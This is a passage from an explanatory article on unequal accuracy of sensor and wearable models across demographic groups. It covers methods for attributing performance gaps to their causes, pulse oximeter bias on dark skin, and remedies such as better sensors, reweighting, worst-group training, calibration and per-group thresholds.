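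Building the shared set requires training a second model to predict which group a reading came from. The readings that are hardest to classify get the most weight. The method needs labels from both groups and enough overlap between their readings. If few readings overlap, the middle term describes only a few people.

In one test, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out people's education, and a new model that included it reached 70% in Maryland. In two other tests, they trained models on samples with too many young people, and the method correctly attributed the loss to a difference in the inputs. When the sample had no one over 25, collecting data from all ages raised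 accuracy from 66% to 73%. When it had some older people, giving them more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. These are good results, but the researchers had created the problems themselves and knew what to look for.

In the noise example, with normally distributed signals, the formula assigns about 0.27 of the 0.284 gap to a changed relation. That is correct for the recordings, and Cai and colleagues list measurement error as a possible cause of such a result. But a tester who overlooked that cause might spend money on new labels or separate models when the sensor was at fault.

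### Sharing a gap among several causes

When there are more than two causes, their effects may depend on each other. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, handle this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. If there are k causes, and v(C) is the change in error when only the causes in set C are present, the share of cause d is

Σ [|C|! (k − |C| − 1)! / k!] · [v(C ∪ {d}) − v(C)],

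where the sum runs over all sets C that don't include d. In other words, it is the average amount that d adds over every order in which the causes could appear. Suppose noise alone raises the error by 4 points, a different mix of ages alone raises it by 2, and both together raise it by 10. Noise adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is 6. The share for age is 4, the average of 2 and 6.

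Most of these combinations never occur in reality, so the method estimates them by giving some of the existing data more weight. It assumes that the tester knows which variables influence which, has measured all of them, and can change each cause separately. It also assumes that the original data include every kind of case found in the new data.

Zhang and colleagues tested a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, trained in the Midwest and used in the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to age. When they added older patients from the Midwest, the performance loss shrank by 36.6%. On tumour images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the losses to changes in the images and little to changes in how the images related to diagnoses.

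The assumption that everything has been measured usually fails for sensor data, because the tester has the reading but not the true signal. The method can still help if the records show who or what produced each recording and label. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied it to brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis. When they changed the person who marked the lesions, the method attributed an average loss of 7.4% to the marking and 1.6% to the scans. When they changed the hospital, it attributed 2.6% to the marking and 6.5% to the scans. Both times it attributed more of the loss to the correct cause, but the standard deviations were larger than the averages, so a single comparison could easily point to the wrong one.

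Other methods need less knowledge of what causes what. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) breaks down by variable both the effect of changed inputs and the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcome, and gives margins of error. Economists have long used a similar approach, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to explain income gaps. Feng and colleagues warn that when one variable explains much of a changed relation, the reason could be a real difference, measurement error, a different definition of the outcome or a missing variable.

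A method by Singh and colleagues first looks for the subgroup that lost the most accuracy, then for the reason. They took a model that predicted readmissions at one hospital and used it at another. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the patients. The method singled out the number of emergency visits, whose distribution and relationship to readmission both seemed to have changed. The researchers suspected that its definition had changed, and found that the two hospitals extracted it differently. After they corrected this, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Unequal sensor noise also causes both kinds of change, because it alters the spread of the readings and the slope of their relationship to the outcome.

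Two methods from 2026 also work by subgroup. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) separates systematic errors from scatter. It can use traits such as age without dividing them into bands, so it would suit skin colour too. *ShapShift* (2026) explains why a model's predictions have changed, but not why its accuracy has.

### What the recordings can't settle

No calculation from the recordings and labels alone can replace the reference measurement. Suppose the sensor in the noise example were perfect, but the groups themselves differed. The true signal has a variance of 1.25 in the first group and 2 in the second, it predicts the outcome with slopes of 0.8 and 0.5, and other influences on the outcome have variances of 0.20 and 0.50. If all the variables are normally distributed, the recordings and labels have the same distribution as in the noise example. A better sensor would remove the whole gap in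 that example but would not help here, because the sensor is already perfect.

A wrong assumption about the cause can be worse than no assumption. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less or because a fault replaces their data with zeros. The researchers simulated both and estimated the model's current performance (its F1 score) without new labels. The table shows the average error of three kinds of estimate.

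| What really changed | Estimate assumes no change | Estimate assumes people changed | Estimate assumes recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming nothing had changed when it was wrong. Leest and colleagues propose logging faults as they occur and reproducing them in older, labeled data. A watch, for example, could store the strap contact and LED brightness with each reading.

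Repeated readings can reveal part of the noise without a reference instrument. If the true signal stays the same, the difference between two readings taken moments apart has twice the noise variance, or 0.5 and 2 in the two groups of the example. Averaging four readings would cut the second group's noise variance from 1 to 0.25, which also shows what a better sensor would achieve. But repeated readings don't reveal an error that is the same in every reading, such as one caused by a tattoo under the sensor. In nutrition research, repeated measurements are usually enough for random error, but systematic error requires a reference instrument (*Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*).

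According to *Does Timing Matter?*, few studies have either kind of data, and estimates of measurement error from small samples can be badly skewed. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* found in simulations that if only some participants can have the reference measurement, choosing them at random is generally better for correcting errors than choosing those with extreme readings. To compare groups, a tester can choose participants at random within each group.

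### Devices, income and groups

People choose and pay for their own phones and watches, so device, income and demographic group tend to be correlated. In MyHeart Counts, women had older and cheaper phones than men on average. Suppose an app has an error rate of 5% on new phones and 15% on old ones, regardless of who uses them. If 80% of one group and 30% of another have new phones, the groups' error rates are 7% and 12%. Comparing people with the same kind of phone would show no gap, so the old phones are the place to look for the cause.

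The more expensive device sometimes records less. *Comparative Assessment of Multimodal Sensor Data Quality* reports that iPhones had less missing data than Android phones overall, but far more missing location data. It suggests that Apple's privacy settings, which require users' consent, contributed to the missing location data. Missing data can therefore depend on the make of phone, the user's choices, or both.

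*Sociodemographic characteristics of missing data in digital phenotyping* shows how hard these factors are to separate. It combined six phone studies with 211 participants and found more missing data among Black participants. But 12 of the 33 Black participants came from a single study of nurses, so the demands of their job may explain part of the difference. According to the paper, differences between iPhones and Android phones may also come from their owners, since iPhone users seem to have higher incomes.

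Statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the device from the effect of the group only if each group uses both kinds of device. If all the wealthier participants have new phones and all the poorer ones have old phones, the tester can't tell from the data whether the phones cause the gap. The tester then has to lend both kinds of phone to people from both groups.

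## Choosing a remedy

A remedy that closes one gap may do nothing for another. In the unequal-noise example of the previous section, a less noisy sensor removed the gap, while separate models for each group widened it slightly. About three-quarters of the 89 papers that Yfantidou and colleagues reviewed reported no attempt to reduce differences between groups, whether or not they had found any.

### Better light

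If oximeters read too high on dark skin because their LEDs emit a band of wavelengths, the most direct remedy is a light source with a narrower band. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation by Bierman and colleagues in which the band's width affected the size of the error, and the small laser trial discussed earlier found almost no difference between skin tones.

In the model that Benner and colleagues used to project the benefit, noise matters at least as much as the systematic error due to melanin. A Black patient with a reading of 94% has a 14% chance of a true saturation below 88%. Removing only the systematic error would lower this to 8%, reducing only the noise, from 4.48 to 3.1 points, would lower it to 6%, and doing both would lower it to 2%. Benner and colleagues attribute part of the noise to the uneven distribution of pigment, so that a slight movement of the clip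 changes how much melanin the light passes through. Correcting the average reading can't remove this variation.

Using light with a narrower wavelength band has practical drawbacks. Makers who use lasers have to limit the beam's intensity to avoid overheating the skin, and filters that narrow an LED's band are expensive and may not narrow it enough.

Another option is to add wavelengths. An ordinary oximeter combines measurements at two wavelengths into a single number, R. Both pigment and oxygen can change R, so their effects can't be separated from R alone. Additional wavelengths can provide a separate estimate of pigment. Yfantidou and colleagues describe a wearable by Hamid and colleagues (2025) that estimates skin tone from reflected light. Its software uses this estimate and the device's identity to correct the oxygen reading, which reduced the errors related to skin tone. But the wearable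 was itself more accurate on some skin tones than on others, largely because some were rare in its training data, so an error in estimating skin tone could carry over into the corrected reading.

A device can also adapt its brightness. In *A Reflectance–based multimodal wearable photoplethysmography (PPG) sensor*, Durbha and Koomson present ChromaSense, which measures how much light the skin reflects and adjusts the LED current accordingly. Brighter light makes a faint pulse easier to detect, but it doesn't correct R because it increases the pulsing and steady parts of the signal by the same factor.

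OrthoAtlanta's *Experimental Pulse Oximeter Accurate Regardless Of Skin Tone, Researchers Say* reports that researchers tested ChromaSense on 50 people and got readings within 1.4 to 2.9% of those from standard oximeters. That is weak evidence of equal accuracy, because standard oximeters read too high on dark skin. A device with the same errors would match them perfectly, so it is better to compare readings with oxygen levels measured in arterial blood. Tufts University's *New Pulse Oximeter Adapts to Skin Color* lists blood flow and age as other factors that alter the signal, so the test should also include people with poor circulation and older people.

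### Correcting a reading by skin colour

A correction in software would be cheaper than new hardware. Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025), in *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, simulated the paths of light particles through six layers of skin, at 43 concentrations of melanin and 11 levels of oxygen saturation. They then added melanin to the formula that turns R into a reading:

reading = aR² + (b + d·m²)R + c.

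Here m is melanin's share of the volume of the outer skin layer, and a, b, c and d are constants. The formula with melanin had a maximum error of 3.21%, compared with 46.67% for a formula without melanin that was calibrated only on the lightest skin.

These figures show how well the formula fits the simulation, since Chan and colleagues used the same simulated readings to set the constants and to measure the error. The simulation leaves out finger movement and poor circulation. It also covers saturations down to 50%, far below the levels most patients have. The researchers adjusted the simulated skin to match measurements from people with three skin tones. They placed the simulated light source and detector much closer together than in most wearables.

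The correction also requires a melanin measurement accurate to within 5%, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose m is 0.20 and the true saturation is 90%. Underestimating melanin by 5% makes the corrected reading 0.8 points too high. Underestimating it by 20% makes the reading 3.1 points too high, which is worse than most of the errors the correction is meant to remove. The two commercial colour meters described earlier differed by 36° on average on the same foreheads. Hospitals don't routinely measure skin colour, which *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* names as an obstacle to using corrections in practice.

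Chan and colleagues also cite an earlier correction, based on the individual typology angle (ITA), that reduced the error on dark skin but increased it on other skin tones. A developer should therefore check the error in every band of skin colour after a correction, including those that had no problem before.

### Withholding poor readings

A device can withhold a reading when the signal is weak. This protects users from wrong numbers, but groups whose signals are weak more often then get fewer readings. Google's camera-based heart-rate system, for example, gave a reading for only 25% of the videos from the group with the darkest skin, compared with 58% from the group with the lightest.

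Repeating a failed reading can recover some of the coverage. If each attempt succeeds 25% of the time, three attempts give at least one reading 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), the same as a single attempt in the lightest group. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they won't be if a tattoo or a dim room is causing the failures. In those cases the device should show the user what to change, such as the strap, the lighting or the sensor's position.

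### More data, or more weight on the data there is

If a group is rare in the training data, the simplest remedy is to record more people from it. Balanced data can help even when the total amount stays the same. In the hand-load study by Rahman and colleagues, the models generally treated the sexes most equally when half the training data came from each. Yfantidou and colleagues also suggest computer-generated recordings for groups that are hard to recruit, but warn that the methods for generating them are experimental and that nobody has rigorously tested their fairness.

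Reweighting is cheaper. Training counts each recording from a rare group several times, so that the group has more influence on the model. The cost is that the model then depends heavily on a few people. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each person. Suppose there are 900 people in one group and 100 in another, and each person in the smaller group gets a weight of 9 to make the groups count equally. The effective sample size is then 360 people, not 1,000. If the 100 people are unusual, their peculiarities now count nine times as much. Reweighting therefore makes most sense when the smaller group is already varied.

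### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. A large group then counts for more than a small one. Worst-group training, known in machine learning as group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the largest group loss instead:

min_θ max_g E_g[loss(θ)],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and E_g is the average over group g. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight q_g, multiplies it at each update by exp(η·L_g), where L_g is the group's current loss and η sets the speed, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Groups with high losses thus get more and more weight.

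Giving more weight to groups with higher loss works only if the same loss means the same quality in every group. In *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025), the groups were languages, and the speech recognition models tended to have higher loss on longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so it received a large weight even though it was among the best-recognized languages. Similarly, if a group's recordings are noisy, part of its loss will remain however long the model trains, and its weight can keep growing at the expense of the others.

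Bartelds and colleagues made two changes. They trained on batches of roughly equal total duration, and they divided each loss by the group's current weight plus a constant α:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η·L_g / (q_g + α)), followed by the same rescaling.

A group that already has a large weight then gains weight more slowly. The researchers tested the new method in 14 combinations of model, language set and amount of training data. Standard worst-group training made the worst language's results worse in 7 of the 14, while the new method improved them in all 14. The largest improvement was 47.1%, where the character error rate (wrong, missing and added characters) fell from 97.2% to 51.4%.

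This is the clearest recent success for worst-group training on audio, but speakers of different languages differ far more than speakers with different accents. Each language also had only about ten minutes of test recordings per source. Wrong labels could harm either version of the method, because a mislabeled group has a high loss and training would push the model harder towards the wrong answers.

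### Separating group traits from the answer

Developers can also train a model to use features that carry little information about a person's demographic group. In one approach, called adversarial debiasing, they train a second model to predict the group from those features and penalize the first model when the prediction is correct.

Rahman and colleagues' network keeps two separate sets of features and uses only one of them to estimate a load. This separation improved accuracy and made errors more equal between men and women. A similar network without it had an average error of 4.17 kg and significantly larger errors for men with four of the five training mixtures, including the balanced one. With separation, the average error fell to 3.42 kg and significant gaps remained with two mixtures. However, the study had only 22 participants, all tested in a laboratory.

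Shamsaie and Modarressi use a similar idea for speech. Their adapter, ORCA, is a small network added to an existing speech model. It learns separate features for the words, the voice and the style of speaking, and training penalizes overlap between them. Each batch of training data also contains equal numbers of recordings from all 24 synthetic voices. On real recordings of accented English, the results were:

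| | WER, best-served accent | WER, worst-served accent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ORCA | 16.1% | 28.7% | 12.6 points |
| With ORCA | 14.9% | 23.5% | 8.6 points |

Every accent group improved. Without the penalty on overlap, the gap was 10.4 points. Without balanced batches, ORCA reduced the accent gap on the synthetic voices by only about half as much. The gain on real speech may be somewhat overstated, because the adapter also trained on samples from labeled collections of real speech, apparently the same ones used for testing. Testing on new collections would show how much of the gain remains.

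Hiding the group from the model is the wrong remedy when the same signal means different things in different groups, as in the earlier example of depression among workers and retired people. Adversarial debiasing also did little to help the freezing-of-gait detectors that Odonga and colleagues tested, and it sometimes made their performance less equal across groups.

### Pretraining

In self-supervised pretraining, a model learns general patterns from many unlabeled recordings, so it needs fewer labeled ones. This could help groups with few labels if the unlabeled recordings include them. Odonga and colleagues report that pretraining on everyday movement significantly improved the fairness of their freezing-of-gait detectors. However, the average gain in the demographic parity ratio was small (0.039), and the study's detailed results, described earlier, are less favourable.

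An audit by Shamsaie and Modarressi suggests that self-supervised pretraining doesn't make a speech model fairer by itself. They scored how well ten speech models' features distinguish sentences regardless of the voice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score differed between accents by 0.041 to 0.055 for four self-supervised models, and by 0.071 to 0.091 for four models built to process the words, including Whisper. But the self-supervised models also scored much lower overall, at 0.41 to 0.52 compared with 0.82 to 0.87. As a share of the overall score, the gap was therefore similar, at 8 to 13% for the self-supervised models and 8 to 11% for the other four.

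### Separate models and personal calibration

Training a separate model for each group can capture differences between groups, but each model has less data to learn from. In MyHeart Counts, for example, the group-tuned models were no more accurate than the general ones. Group-specific models are most promising when each group has plenty of data and the relation between the sensor signal and the predicted outcome clearly differs between groups.

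Personal calibration does not require group labels. Yfantidou and colleagues describe a wrist-worn blood pressure device by Li and colleagues (2025) that needs one reference reading per person. In the simplest form of calibration, the device compares its own reading with the reference once and subtracts the difference from every later reading. This removes any error that is constant for that person, but it also carries the noise in the calibration reading into all the later ones.

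Suppose people's constant errors have a standard deviation of 3 mmHg (the unit of blood pressure), and the device's noise is 2 mmHg in one group and 4 in another. If the cuff is exact, the typical errors are:

| Calibration | Low-noise group | High-noise group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 mmHg | 5.0 mmHg |
| One reading | 2.8 mmHg | 5.7 mmHg |
| Average of four readings | 2.2 mmHg | 4.5 mmHg |

A single calibration reading helps the first group and harms the second. Four readings help both, although the gap between them is still wider than it was without calibration. The device could ask for more readings when someone's signal is noisy. People change, so the calibration has to be repeated from time to time.

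### Separate thresholds

A developer can leave the model as it is and use a different threshold for each group. In the example from the section on blood oxygen sensors, one patient has a true saturation of 91% and the other a healthy 96%, and the device reads low at high saturations. With an alarm set to go off at a reading of 94% or below, and noise of 2 points, the alarm on light skin misses 11% of the first patient's readings and goes off for 40% of the second's. The device reads 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

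| Dark skin | Alarm threshold | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 2 points | 94% | 31% | 16% |
| Noise of 2 points | 95.5% | 11% | 40% |
| Noise of 3 points | 94% | 37% | 25% |
| Noise of 3 points | 96.75% | 11% | 60% |

If the groups differ only in systematic error, raising the threshold by 1.5 points for the affected group makes both error rates equal across groups. If that group's readings are also noisier, a higher threshold can reduce missed cases to 11%, but it causes far more false alarms. Martin and colleagues tested oximeters at thresholds of both 92% and 94%, and a hospital would need that kind of comparison before changing the threshold for anyone.

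Software that chooses thresholds automatically can also fail on new people. On the largest freezing-of-gait dataset, using separate thresholds for each group lowered the demographic parity ratio for age from 0.69 to 0.16. A ratio of 1 means that the groups receive positive results at equal rates.

### Race or sex as an input

People also disagree about whether a model should receive a person's race or sex. The main argument for including this information is accuracy. If the correct answer for the same signal differs between two groups, a model without the information will be wrong more often in at least one of them. Leaving it out doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because a model can often infer it from the signal.

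The main argument against adjusting for race or sex is that they are usually proxies for something else. An oximeter responds to pigment, and *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* points out that race does not uniquely characterize skin colour. Lipnick and colleagues likewise set out to show that researchers can't infer a person's pigment from US race categories. If a hospital used the 95.5% threshold for all Black patients, a healthy Black patient whose skin affected the sensor no more than light skin does would set off the alarm 69% of the time instead of 40%. A patient with dark skin who was recorded as another race would still have the old threshold, which would miss 31% of low readings.

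Using sex as an input has a similar problem when the cause of the errors is body size, wrist size or vocal pitch. If a device can measure that cause, the measurement is a better input because it also works for people who are unusual for their group. If it can't, and the difference between the sexes is large and well established, using sex may still be better than accepting the errors. Race is harder to justify as an input for a sensor because racial categories provide so little information about the body.

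Azarbarzin's team found that the 4% rule for sleep apnea counted fewer breathing events in Black patients. Azarbarzin prefers accurate measurement to race-based thresholds. A race-based threshold would leave the oximeter's error in place, and if manufacturers later fixed the sensor, the threshold would cause errors until someone removed it.

Clinics could instead change the rule for all patients. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* compared the 4% rule with another common one, which requires either a 3-percentage-point fall in oxygen or a brief arousal from sleep. It found that sex, but not race, influenced diagnosis, so a looser rule may leave the racial difference largely unchanged.

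### Do fairness methods make some people worse off?

Critics object that these methods often achieve equality by harming the better-served group, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose two groups have error rates of 5% and 15%. A developer who looks only at the gap would choose a method that raises the first group's rate to 15%, which helps nobody, over one that lowers the rates to 4% and 10%, which helps both groups.

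Yfantidou and colleagues note that critics consider adjustments made after training too invasive or discriminatory, because these adjustments deliberately reduce accuracy for some people to compensate others. They also warn that in health care, the algorithm that is fairest by a formal measure may lead to worse decisions across groups.

One reply is that many remedies don't require making one group worse off to help another. A better sensor can help one group without affecting others, and ORCA improved results for every accent. Another reply is that worst-group training minimizes the largest group loss, and making the better-served group worse does nothing to reduce that loss.

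It can still cause harm as a side effect, because all groups share one model. Results from Bartelds and colleagues show this in a set of six languages, of which Japanese had the highest error rate. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Training method | Character error rate, Japanese | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0% | 13.2% |
| Standard worst-group | 62.2% | 22.6% |
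| Bartelds and colleagues' method | 57.5% | 17.7% |

The new method is better than standard worst-group training for both. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the average error rate across all six languages from 26.0% to 24.3%, but only because the gain for Japanese was so large. Error rates for the other five rose by an average of 4.5 points. This isn't strictly levelling down, since Japanese improved a great deal, but it may not have been worthwhile. A Japanese transcript with more than half its characters wrong is still of little use, while users of the other languages would notice the extra errors.

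Worst-group training can be an even less favourable trade when noise causes the accuracy gap. In the unequal-noise example, it would lower the second group's error from 0.53 to 0.50 but raise the first group's from 0.24 to 0.31.

Making a system work less well for the better-served group can still be right if the harms differ. A few more false alarms in one group may be justified if they lead to fewer missed cases of low oxygen in another. But it makes sense to look first for a remedy that avoids this tradeoff, such as a separate model for Japanese. In the stuttering study, a voice assistant that waited longer cut off fewer people who stutter but would have slowed everyone else down. Letting each user choose the wait time would avoid that conflict.

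### What to try first

The table puts the remedies in order for each cause, with the ones that solve the problem most directly first.

| Cause | First choice | Second choice | Unlikely to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different systematic error | A better sensor or light source | Correction by a measured trait, such as skin colour | More data from the same sensor |
| More noise or missing readings | A stronger signal, better fit or different position | Repeated readings | Separate thresholds |
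| Wrong labels | A better reference measurement | Relabeling by a more varied team | Worst-group training |
| Too few people from a group | More people from that group | Reweighting or pretraining | Changing the threshold |
| A different relation between signal and answer | Measuring the trait that explains it | A group-specific or personal model | Features that hide the group |
| A change after release | Fixing the device or update at fault | Retraining on recent, labeled data | Retraining on old data |

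When there are several causes, it's usually best to start with the sensor and the labels, because a new sensor changes the data used in any later training.

### Testing whether it worked

A remedy may look successful only because the developer tuned it on the people in the test. The test should therefore use people whose data was not used for training, choosing settings or setting thresholds. Before the test starts, the developer should finalize the model and specify the groups, the smallest improvement worth having and the largest loss acceptable for any group.

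The old and new versions should process the same recordings, or if the sensor has changed, each person should wear both devices at once. Evaluators should compare each version with the reference measurement and report coverage as well as error. This paired design needs fewer people, because differences between people affect both versions alike. Suppose the change in error rate varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With the usual 95% confidence and 80% power, about 31 people are enough to detect an average improvement of 5 points in the worse-served group. Showing that the error rate in the better-served group hasn't risen by more than 2 points takes about 155, so a test large enough to detect the improvement can still miss a real harm.

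The developer should also check any scores that depend on the reading. Yfantidou and colleagues point out that a change to a heart-rate model, even one that benefits minority groups, can alter estimates of resting heart rate that depend on it.

The last step is to repeat the test some months later, ideally in another season and after a software update, without retuning anything. The repeat should include some of the original participants, to show the effects of ageing and worn devices, and some new ones. It should also include the old version. If the gap has grown equally with both versions, something else has changed. If it has grown only with the new one, the remedy is becoming less effective. Bartelds and colleagues, Shamsaie and Modarressi, and Rahman and colleagues all tested their methods on data held back from training, but none reports repeating the test later.
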